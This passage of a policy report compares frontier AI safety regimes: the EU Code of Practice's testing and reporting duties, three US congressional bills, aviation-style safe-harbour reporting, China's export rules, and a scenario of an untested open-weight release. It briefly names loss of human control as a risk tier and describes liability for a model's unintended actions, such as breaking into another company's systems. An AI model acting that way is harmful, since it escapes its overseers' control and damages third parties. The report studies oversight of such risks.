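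3. It has qualified outside evaluators test the model too, unless it searches for them and finds none or the model qualifies for an exemption.
4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for mistakes in the tests and for safeguards that fail.
5. It sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

A signatory that finds nothing alarming still has to send the report. The report must explain why the risk is acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would stop holding. It must also include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The regulator can then see whether the company tested, what it found and which standard it used, which resolves most of the kinds of silence described earlier.

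The public may see much less. A signatory publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. A customer comparing two suppliers may still be unable to tell which one tested more thoroughly for dangerous capabilities.

The developer also still chooses its own tiers and decides what risk is acceptable, but the Code requires it to set capability tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. For these dangers, a company can't do what xAI did in 2025 and rely only on a limit on the share of dangerous queries its model answers.

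### Who signed the safety chapter

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed the whole Code, including the safety chapter. xAI signed only that chapter. Meta is not on the list, and neither is DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Zhipu. (The Commission warns that new signatories may take time to appear.)

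xAI's signature is hard to reconcile with its published framework, which defines no level of biological capability. It may have given the AI Office a fuller version, since the Code requires an unredacted copy for the regulator and allows a shorter one for the public. If it hasn't, it isn't meeting the commitment it signed.

Meta and the Chinese developers remain subject to the AI Act if they offer covered models in the EU, but they must show compliance in some other way. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

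### "Similarly safe or safer" models and open weights

The Code reduces the duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing reference model. If the model qualifies for a particular danger, the developer does not need outside evaluators for that danger. If it qualifies for every danger, the developer also does not need to update its report every six months.

xAI made a similar argument for Grok 4.20, that it was no more dangerous than other models already available, but the Code's conditions are much stricter. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also know the reference model thoroughly. The reference can be the developer's own earlier model, or another company's if the developer has the parameters and everything else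 needed for a full assessment. xAI could not use a closed Gemini or Claude model that it had never examined.

Small steps could still add up if each new model became the reference for the next. The Code largely prevents this by requiring a reference model released since July 2025 to have gone through the full assessment. The safeguard is weaker for older models, because a developer can use a model that was on the market before the Code's publication as a reference even if nobody fully assessed it, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

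Under a separate exemption, a signatory need not protect a model against theft if the weights of a more capable model can be downloaded. This is sensible because a thief would gain little, but it also means that an untested open release can lower the security the Code requires of other companies. A signatory that publishes its own weights no longer has to guard them either, but it must still test the model and make its safeguards robust enough for an open release, including against people who retrain the model to remove refusals. That standard would be demanding for Muse Spark Open, but Meta has not signed the Code.

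### Three proposals in Congress

Three proposals for regulating frontier AI were before members of the US Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who would make the first judgement and what evidence the government would have.

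| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Who would decide that a model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | The developer at first, with the government able to step in |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before an advanced model's release | The government, before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | The government, with evidence from its own evaluators; courts after harm |

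Trahan's revision changes the purpose of the FRONTIER Act, which began as a way to replace state rules. The version Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed in July would have set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). All three current proposals would preserve stronger state laws.

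The MONITOR Act would do the most to remove the advantage of not reporting dangerous capabilities. A developer that reported nothing would not get approval to release its model, so it would have to make a case for the model just as a developer that had found a danger would. The regulator would have to judge models using the same ambiguous tests as the companies' own committees, but under different pressures. Officials might delay useful models because people would blame them for an attack but wouldn't notice a medicine that arrived late. Requiring approval before release also wouldn't cover models that developers use only internally, unless the law addressed them separately.

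Evaluators inside companies, as proposed in the draft SAFE AI Act, could see such a model during development. The draft's liability rule would give developers a reason to look for danger even where no regulator is watching. But the rule covers unintended actions by a model, such as breaking into another company's systems, so it may not apply when a person deliberately uses a model to build a weapon. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

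None of the three bills is law. Bills that haven't passed expire when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Protecting developers that report honestly

A law can also reduce the risk of reporting honestly. American aviation has done this since the 1970s with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them, funds the system but may not use the reports to punish the people who wrote them, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

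Someone who reports a violation can also avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. The FAA can still record that the violation took place. It waives the penalty only if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the person was unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
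- the person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

The reporting system for pilots would fit threshold findings poorly if a legislature copied it unchanged. It waives a penalty for breaking a rule, but a developer breaks no rule by building a dangerous model and reporting it. The burden on the developer comes from safeguards, delays and the chance that someone will later quote the finding in court. Anonymity would not work well either. Thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, but only a few companies could have written a report about a model that hacks well-defended systems. If the report did stay anonymous, customers and rivals could not respond to it.

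Confidential reporting could be more useful for employees. The laws in California and Illinois protect staff who work on serious safety risks and report a "specific and substantial danger" or a violation. New York's amended act has no such section. A scientist who thinks a committee should have written "cannot rule out" instead of "below" may not be able to show such a danger or a violation. A neutral body that accepted reports of smaller doubts could notice when several employees of one company shared a concern.

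Another FAA programme is a closer model for companies. It lets an airline avoid a fine if it discloses its own violation before the agency learns of it, stops the violation and fixes the cause. An AI law could waive regulatory fines for a developer that discovers its earlier "below the threshold" finding was wrong, reports this within days and adds safeguards. It could also prevent prosecutors from using the declaration itself as proof of negligence. As in aviation, the law should not protect deliberate concealment or cover harm that has already happened. Victims would keep their right to sue.

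Existing laws give developers little protection for declaring a dangerous capability. Under the EU Code, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but this applies only to incidents and gives no immunity. California, New York and Illinois all excuse a false statement about risk if it was reasonable and the developer made it in good faith. That is fair, but it protects mistaken reassurances as well as mistaken warnings, so it gives developers no extra reason to declare.

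### China's export rules and American procurement

According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the state laws cover any frontier developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, so they could apply to nearly every major one in the world. However, collecting a fine from a company with no American offices or assets may be difficult.

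China could regulate its own developers more easily. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports.

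Licensing could let Chinese officials ask for test results before a developer publishes new weights, though AsiaOne's account does not mention such a requirement. The commerce ministry did list preventing misuse among its aims. Until China adopts a final list, developers must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). Officials who want Chinese models to spread abroad have little reason to make the procedure demanding.

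Two House committee chairs proposed banning Chinese models from federal contract work. The ban would give Moonshot no reason to test Kimi, because it is based on nationality and even an excellent result would not lift it. The government could instead buy only models whose developers had completed a standard set of tests and published a finding for each threshold. That rule would also apply to American developers, and a company could choose to comply with it. Officials could still exclude a supplier separately if they feared espionage.

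Talks between the US and China have so far produced little that would affect declarations. After a summit in September, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). In November President Trump said that he and President Xi agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). An incident channel covers harm that has already occurred, but the two governments could also use it to warn each other that an open-weight model appears to have reached a dangerous level, preferably before its release.

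### An untested open-weight model under each regime

Suppose a Chinese company with yearly revenue of $300 million trains a model using 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The company has no safety policy, runs no tests, and posts the weights on an American website, where anyone in New York or Paris can download them.

| Regime | Does it cover the release? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | No, because the model is below 10²⁶ operations | None |
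| EU AI Act | Yes, if the company offers the model in the EU, because it is above 10²⁵ | The company has broken its duty to test; the Commission can fine it and restrict the model |
| EU Code of Practice | No, because the company has not signed | None beyond the Act itself |
| MONITOR Act, if passed | Only if the model counts as advanced | Release without approval would be illegal |
| China's draft export rules | Possibly, if the technology is on the list | Simplified licensing, with no known requirement to test |
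| Proposed federal procurement ban | Yes, because the developer is Chinese | Loss of federal contract work, whatever tests would have found |

The other two congressional proposals would let the US government block the model if it fell within their scope. Evaluators inside companies would help little here, because the United States can't station officials in a company in Beijing without China's consent.

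If the company had used four times as much computing power, the state laws would apply but require little. A developer with revenue below $500 million must publish only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The AGORA text of SB 53 sets civil penalties only for large developers, and the New York and Illinois laws limit their main penalties in the same way.

If revenue also doubled to $600 million, the company would have to publish a framework and a report on its assessments. It could publish a framework that required no tests of its own, truthfully report that it had done none, and argue that it had complied. If it published nothing, California could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. From 2028, if the company hired an Illinois auditor, the auditor could criticise its internal controls.

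The EU has the strongest case against the original release. The maximum fine under the Act would be €15 million, because that is more than 3 per cent of $300 million, which is $9 million. The Commission could also restrict the model's distribution in Europe, but neither measure would remove copies people had already downloaded.

American companies that host the weights or sell access to the model are easier to regulate than its developer, but the state laws bind only the company that trained the model. A legislature could require a large hosting or cloud company to obtain test results, or commission its own tests, before offering a highly capable model to customers. Someone would then have to test the model even if its developer had not, and an American court could enforce the rule. People could still get the weights from websites abroad, but most businesses would probably prefer a supplier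 they could hold to a contract.
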